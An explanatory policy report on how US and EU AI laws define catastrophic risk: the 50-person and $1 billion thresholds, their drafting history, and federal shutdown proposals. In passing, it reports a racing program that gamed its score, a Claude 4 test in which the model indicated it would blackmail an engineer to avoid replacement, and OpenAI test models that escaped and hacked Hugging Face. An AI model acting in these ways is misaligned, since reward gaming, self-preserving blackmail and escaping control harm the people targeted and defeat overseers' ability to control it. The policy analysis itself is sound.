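# Threat models behind catastrophic-harm thresholds for AI: which scenarios could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage

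## What the laws define as an AI catastrophe

A catastrophic-harm threshold is the number of casualties, or the amount of damage, above which an AI law treats a harm as a catastrophe. The best-known figures, 50 people and one billion dollars, appear in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

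The statutory term is "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model (roughly, one of the largest general-purpose AI models) will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of three things:

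- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

A disaster involving an AI model falls outside the law's definition if the model did none of these three things, however many people died.

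### How much harm, and how it must come about

The act's casualty threshold covers the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, although people often shorten the law's test to "50 deaths or $1 billion". On the natural reading, an incident that killed five people and seriously injured forty-six would qualify. The difference matters because a toxic release can injure far more people than it kills. Even the legislature's own papers contain the error. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, has "more than 50 deaths" in its opening synopsis and the correct wording on the next page. The act does not define "serious injury", which leaves the exact line to the courts.

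The money threshold is an alternative to the casualty threshold, so an attack that hurts nobody can still qualify if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. This includes intangible property, so stolen funds could count as well as wrecked equipment, though a fall in a company's share value could not.

Because the threshold applies to a "single incident," harms from separate incidents are not added together. Ten thousand unconnected frauds of $200,000 each would total two billion dollars, but none would come near the threshold. It is less clear whether the harms from a coordinated campaign would be counted together, because the act does not define "incident."

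"Materially contribute" is a looser test than "cause". If someone kills people with a weapon they built with a model's help, that person is the main cause of the deaths, but the developer's contribution may still be material. How much help is enough remains unsettled. The contribution can come at any stage, since the text covers a developer's work in developing, storing, using or deploying a model. A model can therefore create a catastrophic risk if thieves copy it from the company's servers, or even if the company has never released it.

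The condition about human oversight applies only to the second kind of listed conduct. A model that coaches someone in making a weapon falls under the first kind even if that person directs every step, but a model that helps a hacker who directs every step does not fall under the second.

### Four terms

The law defines *frontier models* as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training as well as the original run. For example, a chatbot model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A program that can only design drug molecules is not a frontier model, however much computing went into it, because it is not general-purpose.

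A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. For example, a small group with some laboratory training might use a chatbot to get past the steps where earlier groups failed, produce a pathogen, and release it in a crowded place. For each kind of conduct it lists, the statute specifies only what the AI model does and how bad the result must be. Anyone judging the risk has to fill in the rest of the threat model, including most of the steps.

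*Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have AI help. Suppose a novice would succeed at some task one time in a hundred with books and a search engine, and five times in a hundred with a model as well. The uplift is then four percentage points. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, shortens the first kind of listed conduct to "CBRN uplift", after the initials of the four types of weapon. But the statutory phrase, "expert-level assistance", describes the quality of the help rather than the difference it makes. A model could give expert-level assistance to someone who was already an expert and provide almost no uplift.

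*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent. Developers can add or remove them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the AI company OpenAI alleges that the company puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting.

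### What the committee heard, and what became law

The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is the best guide to what legislators had in mind. It uses three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which nearly 100 experts from 30 countries wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Malicious use is when people deliberately use a model to cause harm. Malfunction is when a model does harm while people are using it as intended. This includes loss of control, in which a model acts harmfully outside the direct control of a human overseer. Systemic risk arises when a whole society or industry comes to rely on a few models.

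The laws list conduct that matches some of the concerns in the analysis, cover others only in part, and omit many entirely.

| Category | Worry in the committee's analysis | Place in SB 53's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Listed, along with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Listed only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
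| Malicious use | Scams with cloned voices | Only as theft by a model acting without such oversight |
| Malicious use | Propaganda, deepfakes, manipulation of opinion | Not listed |
| Malfunction | Loss of control | Listed, as evading the developer's or user's control |
| Malfunction | False answers, bias | Not listed |
| Systemic risk | Job losses, market concentration, single points of failure, privacy, copyright, environmental damage | Not listed |

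Likewise, the legislature's findings at the start of the act refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but omit systemic risk.

The definition matches the concerns behind it least closely for cyberattacks. The analysis describes "malicious entities", some of them working for states, who use AI to attack companies and infrastructure such as power grids. People direct these attacks, but the definition covers a cyberattack only where no human meaningfully oversees it, so the clause that mentions cyberattacks largely excludes the scenario that the committee heard most about. The definition includes radiological and nuclear weapons, although the committee's account of the risks discusses only biological and chemical ones.

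The committee's evidence for loss of control was a handful of episodes from research settings. A boat-racing program learned to collect points by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race. In a test of Anthropic's Claude 4, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it indicated that it would blackmail him. According to the analysis, experts disagree considerably about how far such behavior points to a real danger, partly because the evidence is thin.

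The stated reason for listing only these three kinds of conduct is marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools and public information already allow. A working group of academics convened by Newsom advised policymakers to consider marginal risk first, and gave the search engine as an example of an earlier technology to compare against. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that each listed kind of conduct required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. While a search engine could lead a user to pages about deadly pathogens, a frontier model could pull the material together and guide the user through it.

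That reasoning works well for weapons and reasonably well for hacking. It works less well for evading control, which is not a task that human experts already performed and AI made easier. It also does not explain why mass persuasion was dropped. The committee's analysis gives persuasion more space than biological weapons and cites research in which chatbots changed people's minds more effectively than humans did, which looks like a marginal risk too. Persuasion was probably dropped because damage to public trust is hard to measure in injuries or lost property, though the analysis does not give a reason. CalMatters (2025) reported soon afterwards that critics thought the law would fall short even if the state enforced it well, because of what its definition of catastrophic risk omits.

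### The evidence dilemma

SB 53's definition mostly covers risks that the committee's analysis calls "less-established" and still a matter of scientific inquiry, such as loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users. The analysis lists deepfakes, bias, unreliable answers, privacy violations and workforce displacement among the risks that have already had effects in the world.

The analysis calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Lawmakers who act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, the harm may arrive before society is ready, and it may then be too late to reduce it. Waiting is most dangerous if AI abilities improve in sudden leaps, because the harm could then come very soon after the first clear warning.

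In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. He wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he also demanded that any California approach rest on "empirical evidence and science". These requirements are hard to meet together, because there is little empirical evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

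SB 53 tries to address the lack of evidence by making companies produce it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement the act, the state relies on developers, who hold much of the technical knowledge, to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons for them. Public bodies gain powers to check what the developers report. The approach imposes little burden if the feared harms never occur, but it yields evidence only about what companies must disclose.

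### What the definition triggers

SB 53 does not ban any model, and no developer needs the state's permission to release one. What the definition does is fix the subject of a set of disclosure duties. Most of them fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a frontier model or begun to, and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA, such a company must:

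- write, publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, what level of capability it treats as dangerous and which safeguards it then applies;
- publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, with their results, whenever it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models;
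- report any "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the report they must produce at each release is much less detailed. The act also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek.

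Under SB 53, a company that departs from its own published framework breaks the law. For example, if a developer's framework rules out releasing any model above a certain level of biological skill, releasing one would be a violation. But the company chooses that level, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that never made such a promise could assess a model as dangerous, publish a summary of that finding and release the model without violating SB 53. SB 1047, by contrast, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

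Compliance with even these duties is disputed. In September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

The definition has mattered most so far in incident reporting. The act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm that has already happened: death or bodily injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, death or bodily injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that subverts the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm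 in late amendments meant to meet industry objections.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got out onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in that law, SB 53. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. When the Attorney General of California sued OpenAI over the attack, the complaint's caption cited the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This was a poor result for a law meant to gather early evidence,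 because an AI-run cyberattack on another company is the kind of warning that the evidence dilemma makes valuable.

Stricter rules may follow. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the Governor of California's November 2026 recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. These would need legislation. SB 53 provides for a yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, of whether its definitions of frontier models and their developers are still right, but the definition of catastrophic risk is not on the list for that review.

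## Where the figures of 50 people and one billion dollars come from

The thresholds in SB 53 came out of two years of drafting in California and New York, and nobody appears to have calculated them. During that time, the number of people fell from 100 to 50 and the damage rose from $500 million to $1 billion. Members of Congress have since copied both figures into a bill that provides for an order to shut a model down, a much stronger consequence than disclosure.

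### Two years of drafts

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, gives the definition as it then stood. A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted if it caused "mass casualties", which the definition did not quantify. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious or violent felonies that a model committed autonomously counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A final clause added other grave harms "of comparable severity".

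This definition determined which models the bill barred developers from releasing or using commercially. In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the harm figures.

An earlier version of SB 53 covered death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025. The synopsis describes the bill as narrower than SB 1047 and as a "light-touch approach", but doesn't explain either number. New York's legislature had just chosen nearly the same thresholds in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported that the act cleared the state Senate on June 12. The text published by the New York State Senate defines critical harm as the death or serious injury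 of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages.

By September, SB 53's figure had dropped to 50 people. The committee had listed its own amendments in July, and none of them changed the figure. The legislature does not appear to have explained the reduction.

Halving the number of people broadened the definition, but other edits over the same weeks narrowed it. In July the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the enacted law kept only the single incident. The July text also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", without the enacted law's condition about human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang used a model to help break into 40 hospitals and did $30 million of damage at each. The July wording would probably have treated that as a $1.2 billion catastrophe. The enacted wording excludes it because people directed the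 attacks, and perhaps also because no single break-in did close to $1 billion of damage.

New York then followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. She also negotiated a chapter amendment, the state's usual way of revising a law just after signing it, and signed it on March 27, 2026. The amendment lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and limited the harm to a single incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the amendment as bringing the law closer to California's, including in some key definitions. This explains New York's move from 100 to 50, but not California's. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

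Illinois had also enacted a law, SB 315, by late July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the main federal bill, groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related.

A federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, left out the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). That bill restored the single-incident requirement and included the figures from SB 53.

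| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Which harms count together | Listed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Related incidents, for cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious felonies by a model acting autonomously; harms of comparable severity |
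| RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident limit | The same four types of weapon; crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Expert-level weapons help; carrying out or assisting a cyberattack; serious crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
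| SB 53, as enacted September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident | Expert-level weapons help; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading control |
| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident | Close to SB 53 as enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident | Help with the four types of weapon, or with a cyber weapon, that is not publicly available; otherwise close to SB 53 |

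The figures of 50 people and $1 billion appear in three texts, probably because legislators copied them rather than choosing them independently. New York aligned its law with California's, and the federal definition repeats most of California's wording.

### Whether the two figures match

One way to test whether the two thresholds are consistent is to convert deaths into dollars, as US agencies routinely do when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule. The agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $13.7 million. The Department of Transportation uses that figure for 2024, and other agencies use somewhat different ones.

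At the official value of $13.7 million per death, 50 deaths come to $685 million, about two-thirds of the $1 billion threshold, and it would take 73 deaths to reach it. The earlier figure of 100 deaths comes to $1.37 billion. The $1 billion threshold falls between these two amounts and isn't very far from either.

The match is much worse for injuries. The same department values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries, enough to cross the threshold, come to about $73 million. A chemical attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody could therefore qualify, while a cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of equipment could not, even though its cost would be about twelve times as high by the department's values.

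Nothing suggests that the drafters made this comparison. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary on the FRONTIER Act, offers a political explanation: the thresholds are probably "as low as they think they can get away with". That is a guess, but it fits the fact that the numbers changed and nobody published a reason.

The figures are arbitrary in the sense that 40 or 80 people, for example, would have been as easy to defend as 50. Most legal limits have this weakness, and it matters little if cases just above the limit are treated much like cases just below it.

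### The European Union and OpenAI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates similar models without specifying a number of deaths. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities of such models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread widely through products built on the model. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure.

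This wording covers harms that the American definitions exclude, including damage to rights and damage that builds up over many small events. It also leaves companies less certain about what counts. A code of practice that the EU published in 2025 reduces this uncertainty by naming four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's definition has no equivalent to harmful manipulation.

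The EU law sets a far lower level of harm where it specifies one. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and a single death is enough to make an incident serious. The European Commission can also ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that refuse, without having to show that any particular number of people would die.

Companies have also set their own thresholds, and OpenAI's is much higher than California's. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if these mean only 2,000 people and $200 billion, they are 40 and 200 times California's figures. An attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe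 under SB 53 but would fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The gap matters because SB 53 leaves much of the risk assessment to the developer. A company that plans for disasters with thousands of victims will often catch smaller ones too, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous at either scale. It may not catch a threat that is inherently limited in scale, such as a chemical release in one building. SB 53 requires large developers to assess risks at the statutory threshold, whatever threshold they use internally.

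### From disclosure to a power to block

The FRONTIER Act would use the California figures, and much of it resembles SB 53. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organization to check their precautions continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of such companies at roughly five.

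The reporting duties mostly do not depend on the harm threshold. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident even if it causes no injury or damage. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably have required a report under the act, although California officials judged it to be outside SB 53's reporting rules.

The harm threshold governs the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would run as follows:

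- The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to respond and to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
- The Secretary can then issue a final order on a written finding. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding about the facts at that time.
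- A federal court in Washington, D.C., can review the final order. Apart from constitutional claims, the developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court before then.

Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can be imminent even if the disaster itself is not. A model that could help someone build a weapon over the next year might therefore qualify on the day of its release. A court could read the clause more strictly, because this reading makes "imminent" add very little to the ordinary definition of catastrophic risk.

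Anthropic (2026) proposed a different arrangement in a June 2026 policy framework, which called for a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The framework contains no figures of its own, but a footnote recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The framework also lists several ways to design and limit the power to block or deter releases. For example, an agency might have to sue instead of acting alone, or might be able to act only on specified violations and not on its own assessment of the risk.

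Those violations included procedural failures. A company that had not published a required risk report, or given an outside evaluator enough time or access, could be banned from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. The agency would not have to prove that a disaster was likely.

The draft bill that Politico obtained in October 2026 appears to be narrower. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, and a federal judge would decide whether to stop the release.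 According to Wilkins's *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (2026), the draft calls a danger of this size an "imminent threat".

An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. However, the reported terms omit at least two parts of that framework: blocking a model over a procedural failure, and automated AI research, which the framework listed as a fourth category of risk.

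### The complaint about 49 deaths

Critics immediately objected to the threshold. TechSpot said it implied that causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people "isn't really a problem". Wilkins also saw the figures as a major caveat to what would otherwise be a government kill switch.

Taken literally, the complaint is weak. The threshold applies to what a model might do, and hardly any forecast could show that a model was able to kill 49 people but not 51. The threshold also would not make smaller disasters lawful. The Anthropic framework proposes that following the federal rules should not protect a company from ordinary lawsuits, and a person who used a model to kill 49 people would still be guilty of murder. The case for a high threshold is that stopping a product before it has hurt anyone is a drastic power, which officials could misuse to punish a company they dislike or favor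 its rivals.

The complaint is stronger when it is about kinds of harm rather than near misses. A model that repeatedly broke into other companies' systems, costing them $20 million each time, might never pose a risk of a single $1 billion incident. Lawsuits could compensate the victims afterwards, but the government might have no power to stop the next break-in. According to TechSpot, under the Anthropic draft no other federal department or agency could suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act is less restrictive on this point. Its emergency procedure is the only route for action based on imminent catastrophic risk, but an agency with another legal basis could still act.

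Whether the figures are arbitrary matters more for a law that lets the government block a model's release than for a disclosure law. SB 53 uses them to define which disasters a company's report must cover. A company describing its precautions against disasters with more than 50 victims would write nearly the same document if the number were 30 or 100. In a dispute over a blocked release, the government would have to prove that the model could cause harm on that scale, against a company with billions of dollars at stake. Forecasts of the harm from an untested model can easily differ by a factor of ten, so the outcome could depend on which side of the threshold the harm would fall, which the evidence is too imprecise to show.

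A threshold based only on size also ignores probability. Consider a model with a 90 percent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 45 people, and another with a 1 percent chance of contributing to one that kills 1,000. The expected toll is about 40 deaths for the first and 10 for the second, but only the second meets the 50-person threshold. The statutory words "foreseeable and material" exclude very remote risks but set no minimum probability. A company writing a report can deal with that vagueness by explaining its own judgment, but an official who wants to stop a release needs a standard that courts will uphold.

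A strict requirement that an attack be imminent would also delay government action. The best time to block a model is before its release, especially if the developer plans to let anyone download it, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Any attack may still be months away at that point, so the government would have to wait until intervening was much less useful.

None of this shows whether the threshold for blocking should be higher or lower than the threshold for disclosure. A higher threshold would limit the use of a severe power, but it would also make missing a disaster more likely. SB 1047 combined a prohibition with a lower monetary threshold than any of the later texts, and the EU's power to withdraw a model has no numerical threshold. A blocking power seems to need either a minimum probability or a trigger that is easier to verify than a forecast, such as a failed test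 or a missing evaluation. Anthropic's June framework had triggers of the second kind.

### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on December 4, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models:

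- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally joined this one, though the two are still talking.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a license before a company could release an advanced model. The government would not have to prove an emergency to keep a model off the market, because the developer would need approval first.
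- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said it targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency shutdown power, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

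For a few weeks in the autumn, a Senate effort looked more likely to succeed than any House bill. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with two Republicans, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that sources considered it the only bill with a chance before 2027. The negotiators had not published a text, but Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats".

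Details came out through aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the senators were considering a "duty of care", which would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a release. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under such a duty, the definition of catastrophic risk would matter every day, not only in an emergency.

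By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could take up a bill only in the lame-duck session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hashim and colleagues did not include the effort among the three bills they counted in December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again.

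## How a scenario is tested against the legal definition

A scenario counts as a catastrophic risk only if it meets every part of the legal definition. The definition is identical in California and New York, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum chart. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the definition in the Illinois law, which the governor signed on July 7, as consistent with both.

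No court appears to have interpreted the definition yet. Lawyers' summaries help little. Latham & Watkins, for example, repeats the phrases about expert-level help and human oversight without explaining what would satisfy them. For now, AI companies interpret the definition themselves when they decide which risks to assess. A company that relied on a narrow reading would not break California's ban on false statements if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A court, however, would have reason to read the definition broadly, because the act, as reproduced in AGORA, "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". New York could settle some questions sooner because its regulators can write rules under the RAISE Act, as Gluck points out, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature.

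### "Foreseeable and material risk"

In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it. SB 53 does not specify whether the developer must actually have anticipated the risk. If the law required actual knowledge, a company could reduce its duties by running fewer tests, so a court would probably ask what a careful developer would have known. A company would find it especially hard to call a danger unforeseeable if the legislature's findings name it.

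"Material" rules out trivial risks, but the act sets no minimum probability. Suppose that releasing a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Using the word in its normal sense, the developer could call the added risk immaterial because the attack remains very unlikely. A regulator, using the word just as normally, could call it material because the release triples the chance of the attack and adds, on average, one death every five years.

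The legal definition describes a risk, so a model that could plausibly help someone kill 500 people poses a catastrophic risk even if nobody ever tries.

### "Materially contribute"

This test appears to be weaker than the one New York first passed. According to Gluck, a harm counted under the earlier text of the RAISE Act only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, and only if the developer's conduct was also a "substantial factor" in bringing it about. The first phrase would have excluded most weapons scenarios. Hardly any of a model's users will attempt an attack, so an attack is almost never the probable result of releasing a model. New York dropped both phrases, and Gluck calls the remaining standard broad.

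The model's contribution must still be material. Translating an attacker's shopping list probably wouldn't meet that requirement, but working out why the attacker's earlier attempts failed probably would. The act provides no measure, such as time saved or an increase in the chance of success, for judging cases in between.

The harm must arise from an incident "involving" a model that does one of the listed things, but the text does not expressly require that conduct itself to hurt people. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, and engineers who cut the power to stop it also black out a hospital, where 51 patients die. The model attacked nobody, but a court might well count the incident because the escape set off everything that followed.

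### "Single incident"

All the harm must arise from one incident, but it need not happen all at once. A pathogen release that kills people in many countries over several months would probably count as one incident, as would a piece of malicious software that disables 2,000 companies in an afternoon. Two thousand separate break-ins using the same method probably would not qualify, since the enacted law dropped the broader wording of the July 2025 draft. A series of break-ins is harder to classify if a model enters one company a day for a month, using passwords from each to get into the next.

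The two measures of harm are not added together, so an attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would meet neither threshold.

### "Expert-level assistance"

Gluck calls this "a relatively high standard", but the act does not define it or specify which kind of expert to use for comparison. A graduate student in microbiology and a veteran of a state weapons program are both experts in some sense.

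Evaluators could apply the phrase in at least two ways. They could ask specialists to compare a model's answers with their own, or they could check whether novices who use the model perform as well as experts. The second test is much harder to pass, because good written advice does not give a novice hands-on skill. The wording fits the first test better, since it describes the assistance and not the person who receives it.

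The help must also concern the "creation or release" of the weapon. Advice on avoiding the police afterwards would seem to fall outside.

### "No meaningful human oversight"

This condition is difficult to apply to cases between a hacker who approves every command and a model that acts without anyone knowing. For example, a criminal might give a model a goal, leave it to work overnight and read the results in the morning. It is an open question whether choosing the goal counts as oversight. The word "meaningful" suggests that a purely formal role is not enough, so a person who approves hundreds of actions without reading them may not count as overseeing them.

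Oddly, the condition means that the more closely a criminal supervises the model, the more clearly the attack falls outside the definition. The act also does not specify whose oversight matters. If a developer's monitoring counted, a company that watched an attack without stopping it could argue that the model had been under human oversight.

The definition covers conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and the statute does not specify which state of mind to assume for a model. For example, a dosing error by a model might kill 60 hospital patients. A careless human who made the same error would usually be guilty of manslaughter at most, and manslaughter is not one of the listed crimes.

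### What the definition leaves out expressly

SB 53 also has four express exclusions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three of them (public information, federal activity and lost share value) among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

Damage from lawful federal activity does not count, whatever its size. For example, the definition would exclude the damage if a US agency lawfully used a model to disable an adversary's power grid. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments. It probably would not cover a model that escaped from an agency's control, because the escape would not be a government activity. Under a separate clause, the act does not apply wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

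The definition excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion seems to add little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure companies whose models run inside other firms' products. If a railway's signaling software fails and a train derails, the developer of a chatbot in the same control system is not responsible merely because the chatbot was there.

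A fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property, even if it exceeds $1 billion. Shares in one large company can lose that much in an ordinary week. The exclusion covers only the shares' value, so if a model stole the shares themselves, that could still count.

### Public information and marginal risk

The remaining exclusion covers information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". It reflects the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought into the debate about AI in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that showing that a downloadable model can give dangerous information proves little by itself, and that what people can do with the model should be compared with what they could already do with a search engine or a model that only its developer controls.

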